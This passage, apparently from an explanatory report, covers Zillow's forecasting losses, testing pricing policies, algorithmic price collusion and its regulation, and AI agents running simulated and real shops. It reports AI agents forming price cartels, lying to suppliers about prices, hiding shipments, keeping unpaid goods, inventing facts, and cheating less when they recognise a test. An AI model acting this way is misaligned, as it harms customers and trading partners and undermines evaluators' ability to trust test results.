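Selection and a changing market could together explain a swing from profit to loss within two quarters, which a steady overpayment can't. Suppose 100 owners ask for an offer in spring, when forecasts are 5% too low, and five accept. Another 100 ask in autumn, when forecasts are 5% too high, and 20 accept. The forecasting errors average zero across all 200 offers, but Zillow loses an average of 3% on the houses it buys because more owners accept when its forecasts are too high.

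How much of this happened at Zillow isn't documented. The company's statements establish that its forecasts were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, that it bought houses for more than it expected to resell them for, and that it couldn't process them fast enough. Barton blamed unpredictable prices, and cited the 10% as evidence that the service disappointed most of the people who tried it. Selection by sellers is an inference from how such offers work. The view that the company relied too much on models of the past, which Fortune (2021) raised the same week, is also an inference. Zillow's official explanation changed too, as the company had first blamed a labour shortage when it stopped making new offers in October 2021 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021).

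Barton thought Zillow could have solved its forecasting problems in most places, but he wouldn't accept the risk at 10 or 20 times the size. Buying more houses averages out independent valuation errors, but it increases the total loss when the forecast is wrong for the whole market. The houses Zillow put up for sale to investors that autumn were worth about $400,000 each. If 10,000 such houses had independent valuation errors of 5%, the errors would nearly cancel out, leaving an average error of about $200 per house. If the whole market ended up 5% below the forecast, Zillow would lose $20,000 on every house, or $200 million in total.

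### Testing a policy before release

Companies usually test a policy in stages, starting with the ones that can do no damage.

The easiest test is a replay on later data. Alibaba trained its ordering policy on data from the summer of 2024 and tested it on data from the following spring. This exposes a policy that has only memorised its training period. When Xie and colleagues trained on just ten artificial product histories, Amazon's training method beat theirs on the data used to decide when to stop training but lost on the test data. With 20 histories the problem largely went away. However, a replay uses the same simulator as the training, so it doesn't reveal a wrong delivery rule. The later data also lose their value if the company keeps adjusting the policy until it does well on them, because it is then choosing the luckiest version again. A replay also contains only events that have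 already happened, and Zillow's historical data included no pandemic housing boom.

Next, the company can run the policy beside the old system. The policy receives today's data and records an order, but only the old system's order goes to the supplier. This can reveal a missing data feed, an order for 5,000 units instead of 50, or a decision that comes too late to use. But this test can't show what the policy's orders would lead to. If the policy would have ordered 50 units on Monday and the old system ordered 20, Thursday's stock reflects the 20, so the policy's next decision starts from a stock level its own order wouldn't have produced. The test also can't show how people would react to the policy's orders, because those orders are never sent. If Zillow had only recorded its offers, it wouldn't have learnt which ones owners accept.

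A small A/B test uses real orders, suppliers and customers, so it reveals wrong delivery rules and people's reactions without anyone having to model them. But it has to run long enough. JD.com's live test of 331 products lasted 30 days, and some of the stock on the shelves at the start must have been ordered by the old system. Rare events are harder to catch. A shock that comes once in ten years has about a 5% chance of falling within a 26-week trial. Testing more products doesn't raise that chance, because they all go through the same 26 weeks.

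An A/B test can also mislead when a policy for one product affects sales of another. Suppose the new policy keeps its half of the coffee brands better stocked, and each sells ten more packs a week. Six of those ten packs go to customers who would otherwise have bought a brand in the other half, so each brand there sells six fewer. The test shows a difference of 16 packs per brand. Once the policy covers every brand, those six sales only move from one brand to another, and the real gain is four packs per brand. Keeping similar products in the same group, as Zalando did, reduces this error but won't remove it if customers also switch between groups.

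A staged rollout, which extends the policy from, say, 1% of products to 10% and then to all of them, can reveal problems that appear only at scale. For example, a warehouse can unload only so many lorries a day. A policy that orders 30% more stock would hardly matter at 1% of products, but would leave lorries queuing outside once it covered all of them. The comparison group also shrinks at each stage, so a company can keep a few per cent of its products on the old system permanently for comparison when conditions change.

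Each stage also has to last long enough for its decisions to show results. A bad milk order shows up within days, but Zillow needed months to find out what a house would sell for. When it announced the closure, it expected to lose another $240–265 million in the following quarter, mostly on houses it had already agreed to buy.

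## What happens when competing sellers all use pricing algorithms?

When competing sellers all use pricing programs, the programs can settle on prices well above the level that competition normally produces, even if each seller set its program only to maximise profit. Economists call this tacit collusion, which means keeping prices high without any agreement or communication. Programs have done this in many laboratory experiments, and profit margins at German petrol stations suggest that it also happens in real markets. A retailer can't predict this outcome with an A/B test, because the test measures how its own new prices perform over a few weeks, not what happens after competitors install pricing software too and the programs respond to each other for months.

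### The competitive price and the monopoly price

Most of the experiments use a simple market taken from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make, and customers can also buy nothing. Seller A's share of the customers is

share = e^((2 − p_A)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p_A)/0.25) + e^((2 − p_B)/0.25) + 1)

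where p_A and p_B are the two prices. With prices in pounds and 1,000 potential customers a day, the formula gives these daily profits:

| A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1.47 | £1.47 | £222 | £222 |
| £1.70 | £1.70 | £304 | £304 |
| £1.92 | £1.92 | £337 | £337 |
| £1.65 | £1.92 | £410 | £197 |

The competitive benchmark is £1.47. At that price neither seller can earn more by changing its own price alone, a situation called a Nash equilibrium. The monopoly benchmark is £1.92, the price that a single owner of both businesses would choose. The profit index places any result between the two:

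profit index = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

If both sellers charge £1.70, the index is (304 − 222) / (337 − 222) = 82/115, or 71%.

At £1.92, each seller is tempted to undercut the other. By cutting its price to £1.65, A earns £73 more that day. But B may notice and cut its own price too. Suppose B notices with probability ρ, and both sellers then charge £1.47 for good. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, show that A does better to leave its price alone if

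δ ≥ (U − M) / (U − M + ρ × (M − C))

where δ is how much A values a pound earned tomorrow compared with one earned today, U is the profit from undercutting, M is the profit when both keep the high price, and C is the competitive profit. If B notices every cut, the threshold is 73/188, so A should keep its price high if it values tomorrow's pound at 39p or more. If B notices only half of all cuts, the threshold rises to 56p. Nearly every business values tomorrow's pound at much more than that, and software that constantly checks competitors' prices makes an unnoticed cut less likely.

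The formula shows only that a high price can last. Two patient sellers could also stay at £1.47 for ever, so researchers have to run experiments to find out which price a given pair of programs will reach.

### Programs that learn by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program chooses among 15 prices and remembers only the last price that each seller charged, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. For every price in every situation, it keeps an estimate of long-run profit. After each period it updates the estimate for the price it has just used:

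new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit now + 0.95 × best estimate in the next situation)

At first the program often tries prices at random, but it does so less and less during training. Nobody instructed the programs to cooperate and they couldn't communicate, but they still reached a profit index of about 85%. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period, the other cut its price too, and then both gradually returned to the high price. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learnt to punish price cuts.

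A newer study, *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026), casts doubt on that explanation. It trained 1,024 pairs of such programs and also found high prices. When one program was forced to cut its price, the other lowered its own in 1,013 pairs. But the other program also lowered its price in 960 pairs when the first was forced to raise its price, a response that would not help keep prices high. The study also calculated the best possible response to each trained program. A seller could have earned 17.5% more on average by planning a series of price changes. The programs hadn't found these plans because they had stopped experimenting. So prices may have stayed high mainly because neither program tried anything else.

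The high prices also depended on which programs were paired. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from different training runs and switched off learning, an index based on prices fell from 67% to 13%. In a similar earlier test by Calvano and colleagues, with learning left on, a profit index fell from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods.

There are practical reasons to doubt that such programs would collude in a real shop. According to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), Calvano's programs needed about a million periods to settle, which is 114 years at one price change an hour. The same paper describes more advanced programs that reached high prices much faster, but only in some runs. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) notes little evidence that companies use Q-learning much for pricing. Other learning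 methods often arrive at competitive prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) paired seven standard learning programs in every combination, in a market where the cheapest seller wins every customer. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings were near the competitive price.

### Language models get there faster

A language model needs no training in the particular market, so the objection about learning time doesn't apply to it. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two copies of GPT-4 set prices in Calvano's market for 300 periods. Each copy received the prices of the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and didn't mention cooperation, retaliation or the fact that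 the competitor was a computer.

The researchers tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. One included a warning against actions that "undermine profitability", and the other included a note that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales volume. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were much higher with the first version, and profits were close to the monopoly level. A manager could easily write the first version without thinking about competitors.

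To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues restarted the runs from an early period and replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The model then set substantially higher prices, so writing about price wars in its notes does affect its behaviour. The main results also held with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, so better reasoning doesn't seem to solve the problem.

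Prices also depend on how a company connects the model to its business. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, two models that set a price every period, using the full history of both sellers' prices, could keep prices high. When the models instead received a summary of their own past profits and chose a price range for the next 25 periods, competition pushed prices down. The summary shows when a high price has failed but not whether the competitor's price moved with it.

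### When the sellers use different models

Real competitors will often buy software from different suppliers. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four sellers in a version of the same market, using the cheapest model from each of four providers with its reasoning turned down as far as possible. With four sellers the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Lee ran each combination 20 times for 200 periods, and the table gives averages over the last 50 periods for most of the combinations:

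| Sellers | Profit index | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

The four GPT sellers charged an average price well above the monopoly level, which drove away so many customers that their profit index fell below zero. If all four sellers charge 3.00, for example, most customers buy nothing and the index is −40%. A negative index looks like the result of fierce competition, so regulators who checked only profits would miss the harm to customers.

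Prices didn't reliably fall when sellers used different models. Gemini always started at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50. Prices usually fell for about 30 periods, after which Gemini and Claude barely reacted to anything, so prices that started high tended to stay high. In the markets Gemini and DeepSeek shared, DeepSeek charged about six cents less and earned more. With only 20 runs per combination, most of the differences between mixed and single-model markets could be due to chance. The clearest exception is the market with one of each model, where prices came close to the competitive level.

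Keppo and colleagues found larger effects from other kinds of difference. They used a smaller open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, with ten runs for each arrangement:

| Sellers | Price above the two-seller competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient, one interested only in today's profit | 10% |
| One that sees the competitor's past prices, one that doesn't | 7% |
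| One large model, one smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

The results for patience and data match the formula. An impatient seller gains more from undercutting than it loses later, and a seller that can't see rivals' prices can't respond to a cut. Keppo and colleagues also conclude that adding sellers breaks up collusion, but their table understates how far prices exceed the competitive level in larger markets. It compares every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. With four sellers and the same demand settings, Lee calculates a competitive price of 1.33. The four models charged 1.63 on average, about 23% above that, which is almost the same markup as with two sellers. By the same method, prices with five sellers were about 15% above the competitive price for five. Adding a third seller raised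 prices, while adding a fourth and a fifth lowered them, though they stayed above the competitive level.

### Ways to bring prices down

The cheapest remedy is to tell the model that somebody is watching. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested this and two stronger measures on pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 models, using the version of Fish's instructions that had led to higher prices. The index here compares prices instead of profits:

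| Measure | Price index |
|---|---|
| None | 57% |
| A warning in the instructions that the market is monitored | 24% |
| Expected damages deducted from profit | 8% |
| A third seller that picks prices at random around the old competitive level | −37% |

The damages equal the probability of detection multiplied by the seller's accumulated overcharge. The models were not given this formula, and their only feedback was lower profits when prices were high. The exact figures are uncertain because each measure had only seven runs, but the ranking is plausible. Lee describes a similar result from another 2026 experiment, in which outside enforcement reduced collusion but a ban in the models' instructions did not.

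Damages would be much harder to apply to real sellers. Garra could calculate the overcharge because the competitive price follows from the demand formula. A regulator would have to estimate that price from messy data, and the sellers would dispute the estimate. Adding a competitor requires no estimate, but regulators can't produce a competitor on demand. A third seller also makes a market more competitive even if the first two weren't colluding, so the −37% isn't purely the effect of breaking up collusion.

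### Do real markets behave like this?

In laboratory markets, demand never changes, costs are known, no new competitor enters unless the researcher adds one, and sellers never run out of stock. These simplifications could make it easier for programs to settle on a high price. The results also change with the model, the wording of the instructions and the information available, so a single experiment is a poor basis for predicting what will happen in a particular industry.

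Collusion can also arise from simple software. Most automatic pricing in online retail still follows simple rules, such as "match the cheapest competitor". *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) had people build such rules on a dashboard modelled on commercial tools. The rules then competed in pairs for 50 periods. Most of the features borrowed from those tools, such as warnings about price wars, raised prices. Average prices were highest when the dashboard offered a ready-made rule that copies the competitor's last move. When language models built the rules instead, models with reasoning abilities ended up with substantially higher prices than people did, while models without them ended up with low prices.

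The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which began to adopt pricing software in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had no list of the stations that used it, so they looked for sudden changes in each station's behaviour, such as more price changes per day or faster reactions to competitors. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such changes appeared within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified.

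A station might install the software because its local market is already changing, which would distort a simple before-and-after comparison. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether each of its stations would. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023), by Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, reports that adoption raised margins by about 15% on average. In local markets with only two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher where all of them adopted than where none did. Margins didn't rise where only some of them adopted.

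Better forecasting alone doesn't easily explain this pattern, because a station with better forecasts should gain even if its neighbour has none. Stations without local competitors didn't gain either. Where all the stations had adopted, each became more likely to cut its price immediately after a competitor did, but no more likely to follow a price increase. This means that no station can expect to win many customers by cutting its price, though a driver might see the quick cuts as fierce competition.

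The study has weaknesses. The researchers inferred which stations had the software and couldn't tell whether neighbours had bought it from the same supplier. A brand that promoted the software might have changed its pricing strategy in other ways at the same time. The data also predate language models. Keppo and colleagues note that companies started using these models for pricing so recently that there is little public evidence.

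Petrol also resembles the laboratory market more than most goods do. Every station sells nearly the same product, drivers have only a few stations nearby, and Germany requires stations to publish their prices. The market is very different for a fashion retailer with hundreds of thousands of products and many competitors. The risk is probably greatest in small local markets where every seller can see the others' prices.

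### RealPage and landlords' private data

The best-known American cases involve the alleged sharing of private data through pricing software, which goes further than separate programs watching public prices. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. According to *The Uncertain Fate of Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), a summary by the law firm Patterson Belknap, renters accused the company of collecting private data on leases, rents and occupancy from competing landlords and using it to recommend rents above the competitive level. Without such data, a landlord can look up the rent a neighbour advertises, but usually not the rent tenants actually pay or how many flats will be empty next month.

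RealPage denies the accusations and argues that landlords can reject its recommendations, which can go down as well as up. By October 2025, a judge had provisionally approved 26 settlements between landlords and renters, worth $141.8 million in total. RealPage and the largest landlords in the case had not settled with the renters.

The US Justice Department had also sued RealPage, and on 24 November 2025 it proposed a settlement to the court. Under its terms, RealPage:

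- may not use competitors' private data to work out a landlord's rent
- may train its software on private data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases
- must change features that push landlords to accept recommendations or that favour increases over decreases
- must accept a court-approved monitor and give the department a written compliance policy.

RealPage admits no wrongdoing. *(Still) All About Algorithms*, a review by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls the order to change the software's features unusual. The Justice Department also proposed settlements with several large landlords, including Greystar, the country's largest.

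Some states have passed broader rules. California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price. The law applies to every industry, even if the data is public. A plaintiff must still allege a conspiracy, but no longer has to present facts that rule out the possibility that each company acted independently.

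New York's law, in force since 15 December 2025, applies only to rented homes. It bars landlords from setting rents or lease terms with software that analyses information from several landlords, even if that information is public or old. RealPage sued in November 2025 to stop the state from enforcing it, arguing that the ban on using its recommendations violates the constitutional right to free speech. In early January 2026 the court had not yet ruled on a request to suspend the law during the case. Briefs on that request and on the state's request to dismiss the lawsuit were due on 27 February.

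### When nobody shares data or agrees to anything

Suppose two petrol stations in California buy pricing software from different suppliers. Each program reads the other station's posted prices and maximises its owner's profit, and both stations end up charging more. The stations share no private data, so restrictions like RealPage's wouldn't apply. They don't use a common algorithm, so California's definition doesn't seem to cover them. Federal law against price-fixing requires an agreement, and the stations never made one. Clark and Ershov conclude that adopting pricing software independently breaks no competition law in most countries.

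Using the same software doesn't prove an agreement either. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a lawsuit against Las Vegas casino hotels that all used pricing software from Cendyn. The customers who sued hadn't shown that the hotels had agreed on anything, or even claimed that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data, and the hotels could ignore its recommendations. Two months earlier, a lower court had allowed a case to proceed over MultiPlan, which recommends how much health insurers should pay doctors outside their networks. That court inferred an agreement partly because an insurer that paid less on its own would risk losing customers. An agreement is easier to infer when a company's behaviour would make no sense unless its competitors did the same, whereas buying software that promises higher profits makes sense whatever competitors do.

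Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators could test a pricing program in simulated markets and flag it if it punishes price cuts to keep prices high. This test would catch a rule deliberately written to do that. It would work less well on programs that learn, because a trained program may cut its price after a competitor's increase as well as after a cut, and may behave quite differently with a new competitor. Bichler and colleagues' results suggest that regulators would also have to test a language model with the same instructions, data and timing that the company uses.

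Even after finding collusion, a regulator would have to decide which company to hold responsible. In Lee's mixed markets, the model that kept prices high earned less than the ones that charged slightly below it. If the regulator penalized the company whose model led prices up, it would punish the one that gained less. Penalties based on profit would fall mostly on companies whose models had only followed.

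## How well do AI agents run a whole business?

A pricing program makes one kind of decision, but an AI agent running a shop must also find suppliers, negotiate with them, keep products in stock, answer complaints and remember what it promised weeks earlier. Researchers have had agents run simulated businesses and a few real ones. The best agents now earn a good profit in simulation. In the real shops with the most detailed records, agents had become fairly good at routine buying and selling by the end of 2025, but people still had to approve purchases and get the agents out of bad deals.

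### A year with a simulated vending machine

Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, created the best-known simulated test, *Vending-Bench 2*. An agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can from one vending machine in San Francisco. It looks for wholesalers online, negotiates with them by email, moves delivered goods from storage to the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. It pays $2 a day for the location, and the run ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row.

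Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. Some suppliers overcharge or try to change the deal, deliveries can arrive late, a trusted supplier can go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, so unsold stock doesn't count. One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

In an earlier version of the test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that failed (Petersson, 2025, *Vending-Bench*). Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or drifted into long digressions from which they rarely recovered. These failures weren't clearly linked to when the agent's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) filled up, so running out of memory probably wasn't the cause.

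Scores have risen a great deal since then. The table combines results from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published in September, with two mid-November results from a Chinese technology outlet, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026):

| Model | Average balance after a year, rounded |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
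| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 |

Each score averages only five or six runs, and Andon Labs gives a margin of error of about $2,100 either way for Claude Opus 5. The order of models with similar scores therefore doesn't mean much. Newer models don't always do better, and Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5. The cost of running the model varies even more than the score. GPT-6 Sol earns 93% as much as GPT-6 Astra, but a simulated year costs $104 in fees with Sol and $810 with Astra.

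Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, according to *Vending-Bench 2*, a description of the test by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The best agent's $16,500 is about a quarter of that. But Andon Labs calculated the $63,000 by assuming about $206 a day for 302 days, and no person had to find the suppliers and send the emails to earn it.

According to Andon Labs, the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and buy their goods cheaply. 新智元 reports that Fable 5.2, by contrast, bargained weakly, paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods, and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. On a can that sells for $2 and should cost $1, paying $1.40 cuts the profit from $1 to 60 cents.

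### Agents that know it's a test

Fable 5.2 was cautious partly because it recognised the test and recalled details from the paper about it. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was staged and treated customers' complaints as exam questions. Andon Labs thinks the model's caution explains only part of its low score.

An agent that recognises a simulation may behave differently in a real shop, by cheating more as well as by taking more risks. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Fable 5.2 a task with an easy way to cheat, then added one line saying that the task was part of a test of behaviour. The model's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. These are quick, tentative results from a single task, but they suggest that good conduct in a test is weaker evidence of good conduct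 at work than it used to be.

Models sometimes behaved dishonestly in the vending test. Opus 5.5 was paying one supplier $1.35 for a soda when it told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had requested and been refused. The new supplier matched the invented price. On another occasion, it cut the prices it had paid by about 21% and presented the results as its previous distributor's price list. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose, which excludes ordinary memory errors.

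None of this lowers the score unless a supplier or customer reacts within the simulated year. A real wholesaler could refuse further orders or sue. Dishonesty isn't necessary for a high score, though. GPT-6 Astra came second, and Andon Labs found no evidence that it lied.

In Vending-Bench Arena, a richer version of the test, several agents run machines at the same location and can email and trade with each other. In four games between the three models that Andon Labs tested in September, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930. All three earned less than they had alone, as one would expect from competition.

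Agents can also collude instead of competing. Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its arena games. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes an earlier case in which Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. The model also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied it. These agents agreed in writing, which goes further than the pricing programs that settle on high prices without communicating. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, so the behaviour can change a lot from one model to the next.

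### Four agents in one supply chain

An average over five runs is little help in judging how badly a single run can go, which matters because a company gets only one run. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues studied this problem in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (May 2026), using the Beer Game, a four-stage ordering exercise. They gave the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory an agent each and let all four order without human approval.

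Only the retailer sees what customers want. Goods take about two weeks to arrive, and each position pays for leftover stock and for orders it can't yet fill. Customers want 4 units a week for the first four weeks and 8 a week from then on. Long and colleagues ran this 25-week game 30 times with each model, with nothing changed between runs:

| Model in all four positions | Average total cost | Standard deviation, as a share of the average | Most expensive run |
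|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 52% | 8,912 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 45% | 8,644 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Qwen-3 4B after further training | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

The comparison group was more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played the same game in 12 classes. Without special help, GPT-5 mini had costs 33% lower than the students', and Qwen-3 4B, a small model from Alibaba, had costs 77% lower. The best set-up, with a budget limit and better information, had costs 80% lower. These percentages are approximate. The students' average cost works out to about 5,900 from the 33% figure and about 6,900 from the 77% figure.

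Students are a reasonable stand-in for managers, since earlier research found that the two groups perform similarly in this game. But the human average may still make the agents look better than they should, because a few teams that lose control of their orders can raise it far above the median, as they did in Jiang and colleagues' experiment. If the same happened at Georgia Tech, a typical student team did better than the average suggests.

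The agents' results varied from run to run even though customer demand was the same each time. The retailer's orders hardly differed between runs, the wholesaler's differed more, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. Suppose the retailer orders 8 units in one run and 10 in another. The wholesaler can't see that customers still want 8, so in the second run it may prepare for growth and order 14, and the distributor may then order 20. When the extra goods arrive two weeks later, everyone has too much stock and orders collapse. The differences also grow over time, because each week's order depends on the stock left from earlier orders. Long and colleagues call this the "agent bullwhip".

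A common way to make a language model more consistent is to ask it the same question many times and use the most frequent answer. The researchers tried this with 10 and then 100 answers for every order, and it didn't help. The agents kept making the same mistakes, such as overreacting to unfilled orders or failing to count goods already on the way. Alibaba's base stock rule prevents the second mistake.

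Limiting each agent's spending to a budget worked better. It cut costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, because agents that had run out of stock could no longer place enormous orders. Qwen-3 4B, which overreacted less to shortages, gained only 3%. Telling every agent what customers wanted that week also cut costs, by 7% to 38% depending on the model. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of how much demand fluctuated further helped the older GPT-4o mini by a large margin, but the more advanced models did worse with the extra information than with that week's figure alone.

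Further training made the largest difference. The method is a form of reinforcement learning that plays a group of simulated games with the current model and compares their costs. In its simplest form, each game gets a score:

score = (average cost of the group − cost of this game) / standard deviation of the group's costs

If four games cost 900, 1,000, 1,100 and 1,400, the average is 1,100 and the standard deviation is about 187. The lowest-cost game scores 200/187 = 1.07 and the highest-cost game scores −300/187 = −1.60. Training then makes orders from high-scoring games more likely and orders from low-scoring games less likely. The version that worked best compared individual orders instead of whole games, judging each order by the costs at its position from the week it was placed until the end of the game.

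Training cut Qwen-3 4B's average cost by 40% and halved the variation. After training, the worst of its 30 runs cost less than its average run had before. The training games used random customer demand, so the model hadn't simply memorised the test.

This would be hard to copy in a real supply chain. All four positions shared one model during training, so it learnt from the results at every stage. When Long and colleagues trained a separate model for each position on that position's own costs, orders became only slightly steadier and some were still extreme. Retailers and manufacturers are usually separate companies, so they would have to pool their data to get the full benefit.

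### A real shop in an office

In 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, worked with Andon Labs to set up a small shop in its San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. *Project Vend*, Anthropic's report on the first phase, describes about a month in which an agent nicknamed Claudius, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran the shop.

Claudius decided what to stock, when to reorder, what to charge and how to answer customers. The customers were Anthropic employees, who messaged it on the company's chat system. It could search the web, keep notes, send emails and change prices. Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves and, without Claudius knowing, acted as the wholesaler.

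The agent, Claudius, was good at finding suppliers of unusual products and refused orders for harmful goods, but the shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted one too, and Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost. It sold them below cost, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value.

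Employees also talked Claudius into discounts. One pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when 99% of the customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

At the end of March, the agent invented a conversation with a non-existent Andon Labs employee. It then claimed it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to email Anthropic's security team. It went back to normal after a day or so, and Anthropic doesn't know why the episode began or ended.

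### The AI "chief executive"

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) covers a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The agent now had software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and a way to collect payment before ordering. Its stock list showed what it had paid for each item. The business grew to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and weekly losses became rare.

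Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away halved. But the manager approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused, and it refused over a hundred. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these gave up the full price of an item, while a discount would have given up only part of it. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning.

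Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite Seymour Cash, the AI manager that was supposed to control Claudius. Both agents ran on the same model, so they shared many blind spots. A third agent, which only designed and ordered T-shirts and other branded goods, was more useful, probably because its job didn't overlap with Claudius's.

A required procedure helped more than the manager did. Claudius had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, both of which were more realistic. This directly addressed the mistake with the tungsten cubes, whereas a manager who approves most requests leaves the original quote unchanged.

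Anthropic judged that procedure mattered more than the manager, but it did not base this on a controlled test. The models, tools and instructions all changed over the same months, and the customers, who were Anthropic employees, had begun to tire of pressing for discounts.

The agents still made mistakes with unfamiliar requests. An engineer proposed fixing a price now for a large quantity of onions in January. The manager liked the idea and suggested 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with the shop paying the difference if the market price rose and the customer paying it if the price fell. At a market price of $0.80 a pound, the shop would have owed $60. Another employee pointed out that the Onion Futures Act of 1958 made such contracts illegal in the United States, and Seymour Cash cancelled the plan.

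When an employee reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius offered that person a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. After someone claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the manager, Claudius announced that an employee called Mihir was the new chief executive. Anthropic had to put Seymour Cash back in charge.

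The division of work in the two phases was roughly this:

| | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4, later 4.5 |
| Agents decided alone | Range of products, prices, discounts, when to reorder, replies to customers | The same, plus refunds, store credits, sales targets and designs for branded goods |
| People approved or did | Purchases, deliveries, filling shelves | Purchases, deliveries, filling shelves |
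| People corrected | Invented facts, such as the non-existent employee | The onion contract, the job offer, the false election |

Anthropic gave the agent no way to pay suppliers, so that it had to check with a person before buying anything. Of the four arrangements of authority, purchases fell under action after approval, while the agent set prices and discounts unattended. Approving the purchases didn't stop the losses in phase one, because even a reasonable purchase loses money if the agent sells the goods too cheaply.

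### Shops outside Anthropic

Andon Labs has had similar results with machines it runs for other customers. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real machines with more than $14,000 in total sales. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in. The report attributes this to weak long-term planning and a habit of putting customers' wishes ahead of profit. One agent sold credit for future purchases at its happy-hour price, which is in effect borrowing from customers. If a customer pays $8 today for $10 of snacks later, the shop has borrowed at 25% interest.

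The agents faced a harder test in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom in late 2025, because journalists outside Anthropic's control tried to trick them. The machine started with $1,000. According to Futurism, the agent ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and the business ended in financial ruin.

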